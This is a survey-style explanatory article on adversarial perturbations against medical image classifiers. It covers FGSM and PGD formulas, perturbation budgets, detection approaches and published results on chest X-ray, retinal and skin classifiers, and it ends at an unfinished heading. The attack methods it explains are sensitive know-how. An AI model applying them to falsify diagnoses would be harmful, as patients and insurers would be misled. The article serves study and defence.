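# Adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers, and whether they are harder to detect in deep networks than in feature-based methods

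## What is an adversarial attack on a medical image classifier, and what does detecting one mean?

An adversarial attack on a medical image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier return a wrong diagnosis. The classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph and returns a label such as "pneumothorax" or "no finding", generally with a probability. Researchers first studied such attacks on spam filters, then on programs that label everyday photographs, and by 2018 on medical classifiers.

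Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) describe an early medical case in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They took ResNet-50, a standard deep network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further to recognise pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in a public collection of chest X-rays. The network classified 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly, with an average confidence of 96.1%. They then computed a faint pattern of brightness changes for each X-ray and added it. The altered X-rays looked the same as the originals to them, but the network misclassified every one, with an average confidence of 100% in its wrong answers.

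The added pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the X-ray that contains it is called an adversarial example. ResNet-50 is a deep network, a classifier with many layers that learns its own features from the pixels. For decades before such networks, computer-aided diagnosis relied on features that people designed by hand. Whether tampering is easier to detect in the older kind of classifier depends on how each kind classifies an image.

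### Two ways to build the classifier

To use a feature-based classifier, someone first outlines the region of interest, such as a tumour on a brain scan, by hand or with a segmentation program. Software then measures that region using formulas that people wrote in advance. *Image biomarkers and explainable AI* (Rundo and Militello, 2024) lists the main families of measurements. The simplest describe the spread of brightness values in the region, and others describe its size and shape.

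Texture is harder to measure. A grey-level co-occurrence matrix, introduced in 1973, counts how often a pixel of one brightness sits next to a pixel of another. In a smooth region most neighbours match, so the counts concentrate on the matrix's diagonal, while in a speckled region they are more spread out. Local binary patterns compare each pixel with its neighbours and record brighter or darker as a string of ones and zeros. *A Survey on Recent Advancements for AI Enabled Radiomics in Neuro-Oncology* (Anwar, Altaf and colleagues, 2019) reports that these codes still work when contrast changes but become less effective as noise increases. The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, counts the directions of edges in each part of the image. In radiology, standardised measurements of intensity, shape and texture from a region of a scan are called radiomic features.

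The software can produce far more features than a small study can support. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients per feature. Researchers therefore discard features that change when a different reader draws the outline, features that barely vary between patients, and features that nearly duplicate one another (often defined as a correlation above 0.90). A standard learning method then uses the remaining features to make a diagnosis. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour rule gives a new case the label of the most similar cases in the training data. The support vector machine was the most common choice in the brain-tumour studies that Anwar and colleagues collected.

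A deep network starts from the pixels themselves, after some resizing and rescaling. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from those of the layer before. These numbers are the network's activations, and those of a late layer also go by the name of deep features. The last layer produces one score z for each possible diagnosis, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(diagnosis k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

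Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step so that these probabilities better match the labels that doctors gave the training images. Even a fairly small network, such as the one that Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) tuned in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia and from healthy lungs, has just under seven million parameters. Nobody chooses what the layers compute, and as Rundo and Militello put it, there is no control over which features the model will extract or over their meaning.

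A system can combine the two kinds. Anwar and colleagues describe one that predicted the survival of brain-tumour patients by applying a support vector machine to features from a deep network. The two kinds therefore differ in whether a person designs the features or training produces them. Both can use the same learning method to make the final prediction.

Computer-aided diagnosis relied mainly on hand-designed features from its commercial beginnings, around when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first mammography system in 1998, until the mid-2010s. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, date deep networks' breakthrough to 2015, when the family that includes ResNet-50 far surpassed conventional methods on general image tasks. In April 2018 the FDA announced its first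 approval of an image-reading algorithm that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

Feature-based methods are still used, especially in cancer research. They work with moderate numbers of patients, where a deep network tends to memorise its training images, and a clinician can check which measurements determined the result. Rundo and Militello advise choosing between the two approaches for each study, and note that the older methods perform about as well on some data.

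### The terms of an attack

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the definition that most of the field uses. Let x be an image with correct label y, let f be the classifier, and let δ be the perturbation. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε.

In most medical studies, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and its limit, ε, is called the perturbation budget. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by up to one level. The budget does not limit how many pixels can change, so an attacker can alter the whole image at once.

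Papers can use different brightness scales, so their budgets are not always directly comparable. Gabriel and Yusuf used an ε of 0.021, which is 2.1% of the full brightness range, or about five levels. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) used 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the range, or two to three levels.

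An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. When there are only two possible answers, such as pneumothorax or no finding, the two kinds of attack are the same. They differ when a classifier chooses among many diagnoses, where someone who wants payment for a specific procedure needs a specific false finding.

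Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute the perturbation directly on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters. One option is then to train a substitute classifier, called a surrogate, and compute a perturbation on it in the hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box setting the most realistic one for medicine, and they studied its strictest form, in which the attacker cannot even send test images to the target and see its outputs.

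Attacks in which the attacker has partial knowledge, between these extremes, are called grey-box by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. One of its examples, particularly relevant to feature-based classifiers, is a system that extracts features before learning, as in some healthcare applications, where it matters whether the attacker knows which features are used. Radiomics features have published standard definitions, so an attacker could look up the formulas, but not which features a particular hospital's system kept.

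Studies of attacks and studies of detection both report their results as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The positive cases are sick patients for a diagnostic classifier and tampered images for a detector, which is a test that labels an input as tampered or untouched. An AUC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. An attacked classifier can fall below 50%, and one with an AUC near zero ranks nearly every healthy patient as sicker than nearly every sick one.

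Even a detector with a high AUC can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when tampered images are rare. A detector with an AUC of 98% might, at a reasonable alarm threshold, catch 93% of tampered images and wrongly flag 7% of untouched ones. In a hospital with 10,000 X-rays, ten of them tampered, it would catch about nine and raise about 700 false alarms.

Bortsova and colleagues used the AUC to check that an adversarial perturbation is more than ordinary noise. Their chest X-ray classifiers had an AUC of 0.75 on clean images. Perturbations with an ε of 0.02, computed on a surrogate model, lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.57. When the researchers moved the same pixel changes to random places, the AUC returned to 0.75. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size. A detector that only measures how much noise an image contains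 would not distinguish the harmful pattern from the harmless one.

### What does not count as an adversarial attack

Other kinds of tampering can also produce a false diagnosis, and they require different detection methods. NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In poisoning, which happens during training, the attacker inserts or alters training images or their labels, and the classifier learns something false. An adversarial attack happens after training and alters only the input image, so auditing the training data or the classifier's parameters would not reveal it.

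A forger adds or removes signs of disease, which may mislead a doctor as well as the classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves a diseased image looking diseased and a healthy one looking healthy. Jercich, in *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*, reported that University of Pittsburgh researchers falsified mammograms in this way and led both the model and human experts to wrong conclusions. Forged images can also be wholly synthetic. In RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), radiologists' years of experience did not correlate with their success at spotting X-rays generated by a general-purpose AI model. With either kind of forgery, the classifier may read the image correctly even though the image itself is false.

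It is not always clear whether an altered image is an adversarial example or a forgery. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had an image generator redraw each X-ray, rather than adding a bounded pattern to its pixels, and steered the generator towards versions that the classifier would get wrong. They argue that such an attack is clinically meaningful only if the classifier's answer changes while the human reading stays the same. When they asked clinicians to check, the reading was unchanged for 95.9% of the images in the single-disease task, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease task. Roughly a quarter of the images in the second task may therefore have been closer to forgeries than to adversarial examples. Very few studies of pixel perturbations check this with clinicians, and most assume that a small ε keeps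 the human reading unchanged.

### Four places where tampering might show

A doctor might detect an attack by seeing the change in the image, which is easier in chest X-rays than in other images. Bortsova and colleagues compared original and altered images side by side. At an ε of 0.02, they could make out a subtle disturbance in the X-rays, while photographs of the retina and slides of tissue looked almost untouched. But Gabriel and Yusuf judged a perturbation of about twice that size invisible on chest X-rays, so people's judgments of what is visible vary. Detection is also harder in practice than in these comparisons, because a radiologist has no clean copy to put next to the image. In their review, *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) accept that attacks on radiology systems may be imperceptible to radiologists.

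A calculation on the pixels may detect a perturbation that the eye misses. Pal and colleagues point out that the methods that compute perturbations can leave fine-grained patterns and altered image statistics unrelated to the anatomy or the scanner. A detector that looks for these traces needs only the image and does not have to know which classifier will receive it.

A third approach is to run the classifier again on a blurred, flipped or slightly shifted copy of the image and check whether its answer changes. A finely arranged perturbation may stop working when its arrangement is disturbed, whereas a real sign of disease should still be recognizable. Gabriel and Yusuf used such copies to correct the classifier's answers, not to detect attacks. The classifier was right on 61.3% of 150 attacked X-rays. A majority vote over five flipped and shifted copies raised that to 72.7%, so some answers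 did change back to the correct diagnosis. Blurring lowered it to 34.7%, about what guessing among three diagnoses would give. They did not report how blurring affects the classifier on unattacked images. If it often changes those answers too, a detector based on blurring would raise frequent false alarms.

The last place a detector can look is inside the classifier, at the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. In a deep network, these are the activations. A typical detector of this kind learns to tell the activations of known clean images from those of known tampered images. In a feature-based classifier, the inner numbers are measurements of the image, such as a contrast value or a count of vertical edges, and a person can judge whether each one is plausible for a lung. Because these measurements are also image statistics, checking them is nearly the same as checking the image's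 statistics.

Inspecting the image by eye or by its statistics does not involve the classifier's internal workings. The type of classifier can then affect detection only indirectly, if fooling one type takes a larger or more conspicuous perturbation than fooling the other. The argument that deep networks are opaque applies to detection methods that examine those internal workings.

### The claim

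Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) make that argument in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. After describing how an attacker could cause a misdiagnosis, they add that because a deep network works "in a black-box way", the "falsified decision could hardly be recognised". "Black-box" here means that people cannot follow the network's reasoning, and does not refer to what the attacker knows. Stated as a comparison, the claim is that an adversarial attack is harder to detect in a deep network than in a feature-based classifier, because nobody can say what the network's internal values should look like.

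The same paper contains the best-known evidence against the argument that attacks on deep networks are harder to detect because the networks are opaque. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the deep features of attacked networks and reached an AUC above 98% against every attack they tried, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. This worked because the features of tampered images differed from those of clean ones, even if no one could interpret the features. The argument from opacity confuses explaining a decision with noticing that something is wrong with it. However, the experiments included no feature-based classifiers, so they show that detection in deep networks can be easy, but not whether it is as easy as in feature-based methods.

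How hard a classifier is to fool is a separate question from how easy the attacks on it are to detect. Ma and colleagues found that networks for medical images take less perturbation to fool than networks for everyday photographs, but that the attacks were easy to detect. A feature-based classifier could in principle be the reverse, hard to fool but with successful attacks that are hard to detect. Finlayson and colleagues noted that older learning systems are not immune to attack.

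*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* tested five types of detector on lung CT, mammograms and MRI, and found that a larger attack budget (ε) made the classifier less accurate and the detectors more accurate. A comparison between two kinds of classifier can therefore favor either one if the budgets differ. A fair comparison would hold the budget fixed or report detection at equal rates of successful attack.

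It would also have to specify the attacker. A detector that works against an attacker who doesn't know about it may fail against an aware attacker, who designs the perturbation to evade it. Bortsova and colleagues surveyed the defences available at the time and wrote that nearly all either stopped only some attacks, hardly worked against very small perturbations, or were easy to defeat once the attacker knew about them.

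## How is the perturbation computed, and why can so small a change flip a diagnosis?

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation with the same mathematics that trains the classifier. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a classifier with parameters θ does badly on an image x with correct label y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and about 3 when it is 0.05. The training program calculates how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. These rates form the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the program moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

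An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). The gradient has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it slightly would. The larger the entry, in either direction, the stronger the effect. The calculation takes about as much computation as a training step on one image.

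### From the gradient to a perturbation

The attacker wants the largest loss that the perturbation budget ε allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ is the perturbation and δ_i is the change to pixel value i. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong diagnosis and minimises the loss instead.

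For very small changes, the loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

where g_i is entry i of the gradient. Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, setting δ_i to +ε where g_i is positive and to −ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

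δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one. FGSM disregards the size of each entry because the budget limits each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a weak effect is worth changing by the full amount. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change how GoogLeNet, a deep network for everyday photographs, classified a picture by altering its pixels by a single brightness level.

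The straight-line approximation gets worse further from the original image. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

In this formula, x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size, usually well below ε. The projection Π moves any pixel whose total change exceeds ε back to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction, and later steps can only keep it there or move it back toward its original value.

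PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. For each of five images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers, although the perturbations lay far apart. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Because a single image has a great many perturbations that work about equally well, a detector cannot simply search for one known pattern.

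Both methods compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the classifier's answer on most images an attacker adds it to. An adversarial patch covers only a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount, so it is usually easy to see.

### A linear example

A very simple classifier shows how tiny changes add up. It multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability of disease:

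s = Σ_i w_i x_i + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for deep networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and a diseased patient's image has a score s of 3. The classifier then gives a 0.95 probability of disease.

The attacker subtracts 1/255 from every pixel value with a positive weight and adds 1/255 to every one with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. Together, the 150,528 changes lower it by about 5.9. The score falls to −2.9 and the probability of disease to 0.05, although no pixel has changed by more than one brightness level.

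If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by 0.01/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015 (one standard deviation), far too little to matter. In general, with n pixel values and weights of size m, matched signs move the score by εmn and random signs by about εm√n, so the matched pattern is stronger by a factor of √n, here 388. This would also explain why the perturbations Bortsova and colleagues made to chest X-rays became harmless when they moved the pixel changes to random places.

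It also suggests that training on random noise should give little protection, and Goodfellow and colleagues found this in a small deep network that classified handwritten digits. FGSM produced an error rate of 89.4% on the original network. Networks trained with random noise of the same size had error rates of 86% to 90%, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

The attack also worked on a real linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The digit images have only 784 pixels, so there are fewer small effects to add up, and the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People could still read the digits. This weakness doesn't require a deep network, so linear classifiers that use hand-designed features could share it if pixel changes can shift enough of those features.

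### What the example leaves out

The example keeps the weights at 0.01 for images of any size. In practice the weights would probably shrink as images got larger, because the score of an ordinary image is also a sum over all the pixels. If the weights halved whenever the number of pixels doubled, εmn would stay the same. A large number of pixels is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Fragility also depends on how the weights relate to the variation among real images.

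*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) offers an alternative explanation. Real images hardly vary in some directions, where a direction is a particular combination of pixel changes. A classifier can be very sensitive in such a direction without making more mistakes on ordinary images, and an attacker can then change its output by altering an image slightly in that direction.

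Image size does seem to matter in real networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the content. The higher the resolution, the less distortion an attack needed to reach a given success rate. Forcing one particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and this gap also narrowed as resolution rose.

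Several mathematicians have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, but their theorems assume that the images of each class are spread widely through the space of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of that space occupied by real classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry or from the way deep networks are built.

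A deep network also has no fixed weight for each pixel. Most of its units act as switches that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As long as the same units stay on, the network's scores are exactly linear in the pixels, and the gradient gives the weights. When a change to the image turns a unit on or off, the weights change. A shift like the 5.9 above is therefore exact only if the same units are on for the attacked image as for the original.

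### Is the network too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are nearly linear, while many researchers at the time blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers choose units that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and a function that is nearly linear in many thousands of inputs is open to the attack in the example.

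They had some evidence for this beyond the success of FGSM. When they moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the network's scores followed nearly straight lines, and its wrong answers covered long unbroken stretches rather than isolated points. They also tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples computed on a deep network. When both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, whereas a much less linear classifier agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time. This fits their view that deep networks partly resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, which would also help explain why attacks transfer.

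Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the assumption that networks are locally linear. Their algorithm finds every point along a line between two images at which the network switches from one linear piece to another. The path from an image to its adversarial example crossed many pieces, and they rejected the assumption for several networks. Networks trained with one defence were also more linear than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the theory that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

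Another difficulty for the linear explanation is that PGD works better than FGSM. If the network were linear throughout the perturbation budget, FGSM's single step would already give the best perturbation, as it does for the classifier of 3s and 7s. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make this objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

The strict version of the linear explanation therefore looks wrong for deep networks, but these objections don't rule out a weaker version. Many small effects can still add up to a large one when the network's weights change along the way, as long as the attacker recalculates the direction often enough, as PGD does.

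### Patterns that people cannot see

Even the weaker version does not explain why training makes a network so sensitive to faint patterns in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the patterns really do help to predict the label. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

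E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

E is the average over images. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In a chest X-ray, a large opaque area might be a robust feature, while a regular texture that varies by only one brightness level might be non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones. An attacker can then reverse the faint texture without changing the opaque area.

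To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture until the network classified it differently, then relabelled it with the new class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

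The perturbations evidently contained patterns that occur in real photographs of the labelled class. If they had been meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gets 10% of ordinary photographs right. With wrong labels chosen at random, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled as cats. Relying on the visible content would then have led the network to wrong answers on ordinary photographs, but it still got 43.7% right.

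This could also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar faint patterns. In the same paper, attacks transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

Goh (2019) narrowed the claim in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointing out that a perturbation towards "cat" can also add faint traces of visible cat features. With randomly chosen labels, a simple model that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, more than twice chance. With fixed wrong labels it scored 6.8%, below chance, so the 43.7% result, which used fixed wrong labels, is the more convincing of the two.

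Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not a set of others trained for the same task. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the relabelled pictures learned almost nothing about the true classes. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit the quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply, but argued that removing such quirks would not remove the attacks that use predictive patterns.

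It is also debatable whether these patterns carry any information about the objects themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using several methods, some of which do not need labels. On one set of small photographs, a network that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it would have had with normal images. A network that learned to match altered copies of the same image kept only 7.4%, compared with 77.5% when it was trained on robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Diagnostic classifiers usually learn from labels, however, so they may still rely on these shortcuts.

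The two explanations are compatible. If faint patterns are useful for classification, training could spread small weights over many pixels, and an attacker could then exploit them all at once, as in the linear example. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest how this might work inside a network. A network can represent more features than a layer has units by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Slightly activating many overlapping features can then add up to a strong false signal for another one.

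Among small models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap between features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, the researchers could test only the effect of adversarial training, and an indirect measure suggested that it reduced overlap there too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In its experiments on synthetic data, where the robust features were chosen in advance, adversarial training made the models drop exactly the non-robust ones.

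Salvatore and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are the full explanation. They generated images that a standard ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one class and found that these images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. If the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, almost any picture has one of them close by. More robust networks had far fewer such directions, but this is a correlation, and researchers still do not agree on a cause.

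### A test on medical images

Most of these experiments used everyday photographs or digits. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images from MedMNIST, a public collection. The sets include tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound.

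For each set, Mouton and colleagues trained a deep network and kept the training images that it classified correctly. They picked a random target diagnosis for each image, altered the image with 100 steps of PGD on a budget of 4/255 so that the network gave that diagnosis, and relabelled the image to match. To a specialist, the new training set would look like the old one with the labels scrambled. They then trained a second network on this set alone and tested it on untouched images with their true labels.

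The second network scored well above chance on all five sets, measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common diagnoses do not dominate. It scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Another network, trained adversarially to discourage it from using non-robust features, reached 83.7% on the same X-rays. For that task, patterns that people cannot see were almost as informative as the features that survive an attack.

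Mouton and colleagues then tested how networks of each kind coped when the images changed. They used ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression, and separately a strong set of attacks with the same budget of 4/255. The balanced accuracies for two of the image sets were:

| Test images | Tissue slides, ordinary training | Tissue slides, adversarial training | Retinal scans, ordinary training | Retinal scans, adversarial training |
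|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89% | 76% | 83% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 25% | 46% | 28% | 61% |
| Attacked | about 0% | 57% | about 0% | 59% |

Ordinary training gave the best results on unaltered images in all five sets, so non-robust features help with diagnosis as long as the images resemble the training data. But networks that had learned only from non-robust features fell to just above chance on most of the corrupted sets and to about zero under attack. On the chest X-rays, however, non-robust features still worked well on corrupted images, and adversarial training brought no advantage.

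These results support the idea that a small perturbation can flip a diagnosis because part of the network's evidence consists of faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, but how large a part is uncertain. The target diagnoses were random, and Goh found that visible features can leak into the perturbations under this design, so the 59.2% figure may partly reflect features that a pathologist could see. The networks were not trained on corrupted images, and such training might have narrowed the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than a hospital scan. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not yet tested this.

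## How badly do deep clinical classifiers fail under attack?

The pneumothorax classifier that got every altered X-ray wrong was one of three that Finlayson and colleagues attacked. The other two detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin and diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye. All three were ResNet-50 networks first trained to label everyday photographs. Before the attack, their AUCs were 0.91 for retinopathy (compared with 0.94 for published systems), 0.94 for pneumothorax (compared with 0.90) and 0.86 for melanoma (compared with 0.91 to 0.94), so only the melanoma classifier was clearly weaker.

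The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an ε of 0.02, which is about five brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the black-box version, Finlayson and colleagues separately trained another ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

They also tried adversarial patches. They designed each patch on the whole training set, placing it at random positions and angles, so that it would push any image towards a chosen diagnosis. As a control, they pasted in natural patches, made from the images that the classifier most confidently gave that diagnosis. The classifiers' accuracy was:

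| Test images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time. An accuracy of 0% therefore means that the attacker fully controlled the diagnosis. The black-box PGD attacks were weaker, but the classifiers' average confidence stayed above 90%, so their confidence would not have warned users of an attack.

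Accuracy understates the damage done by the natural patches. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, close to chance. X-rays with no finding far outnumber those with pneumothorax in this collection, so a classifier can be right more than 90% of the time while barely distinguishing between the two. Adversarial patches did much more damage, reducing the AUC to almost zero on all three tasks.

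### Failure at a single brightness level

Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three tasks, with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the basic iterative method, which resembles PGD but starts from the original image rather than a random point near it, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct diagnosis's score and the highest score of any other diagnosis. At a budget of 1/255, the three multi-step attacks reduced every classifier's accuracy to below 0.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step, reduced accuracy to 1.2% on retinal photographs and 1.9% on X-rays, but only to 30% on skin photographs.

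On chest X-rays, an even smaller PGD perturbation, limited to 0.3/255, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.56%. In an image with the usual 256 brightness levels, this change is less than one level, so saving the altered image in the same format would round it away. Results with perturbations this small are better evidence of how sensitive the network is than of what an attacker could do in practice.

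Ma and colleagues also trained chest X-ray classifiers with three and four classes, and these were easier to fool. At 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. But accuracy on unaltered X-rays also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%. The extra diagnoses, mass and nodule, may have been harder to recognise, which would leave more images close to being misclassified.

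The two-class chest X-ray classifier was poor even on unaltered images, with an AUC of only 61% despite 94% accuracy. Both figures are possible only because the classes are so unequal. If half of the X-rays had shown pneumothorax, 94% accuracy would have guaranteed an AUC of at least 88%. The classifier's collapse is therefore weak evidence of how a competent one would behave under such small perturbations. The retinal and skin classifiers provide better evidence, because they had AUCs of 82% and 79% and also collapsed.

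### Are medical classifiers unusually fragile?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their own attacks generally succeeded with perturbations of less than 1/255, while they cite more than 8/255 for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

The two figures measure different things. The ImageNet figure comes from another team's targeted attacks, whereas Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, mostly on two-class classifiers. Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones on ImageNet because any of 999 wrong answers will do. Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed an ImageNet network's answer by altering pixels by a single brightness level, though they showed only one example.

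This mismatch may not account for the whole gap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that at high resolution, forcing a particular wrong answer takes only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer. Settling the question would require running the same untargeted attack on classifiers of medical and everyday images with equal numbers of classes and similar accuracy.

Ma and colleagues made one like-for-like comparison, on a handful of images. They altered each image in two directions at once, one computed from the network under attack and the other from separately trained networks, and plotted the loss for changes of up to 8/255. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the everyday ones. A steep loss means that a small change to the image greatly worsens the answer, which is almost the same thing as fragility. The comparison doesn't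 explain why the loss is steep.

Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, so larger areas of the image affect the network's output. They consider this a partial explanation, because many photographs have complex textures too. They favour the second reason, that a network designed for 1,000 classes is far too large for a simple medical task. In support of this, the patterns in the network's middle layers looked much simpler for medical images than for photographs. However, they used ResNet-50 throughout, so they could not tell whether a smaller network would have been harder to fool.

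### Does a smaller network help?

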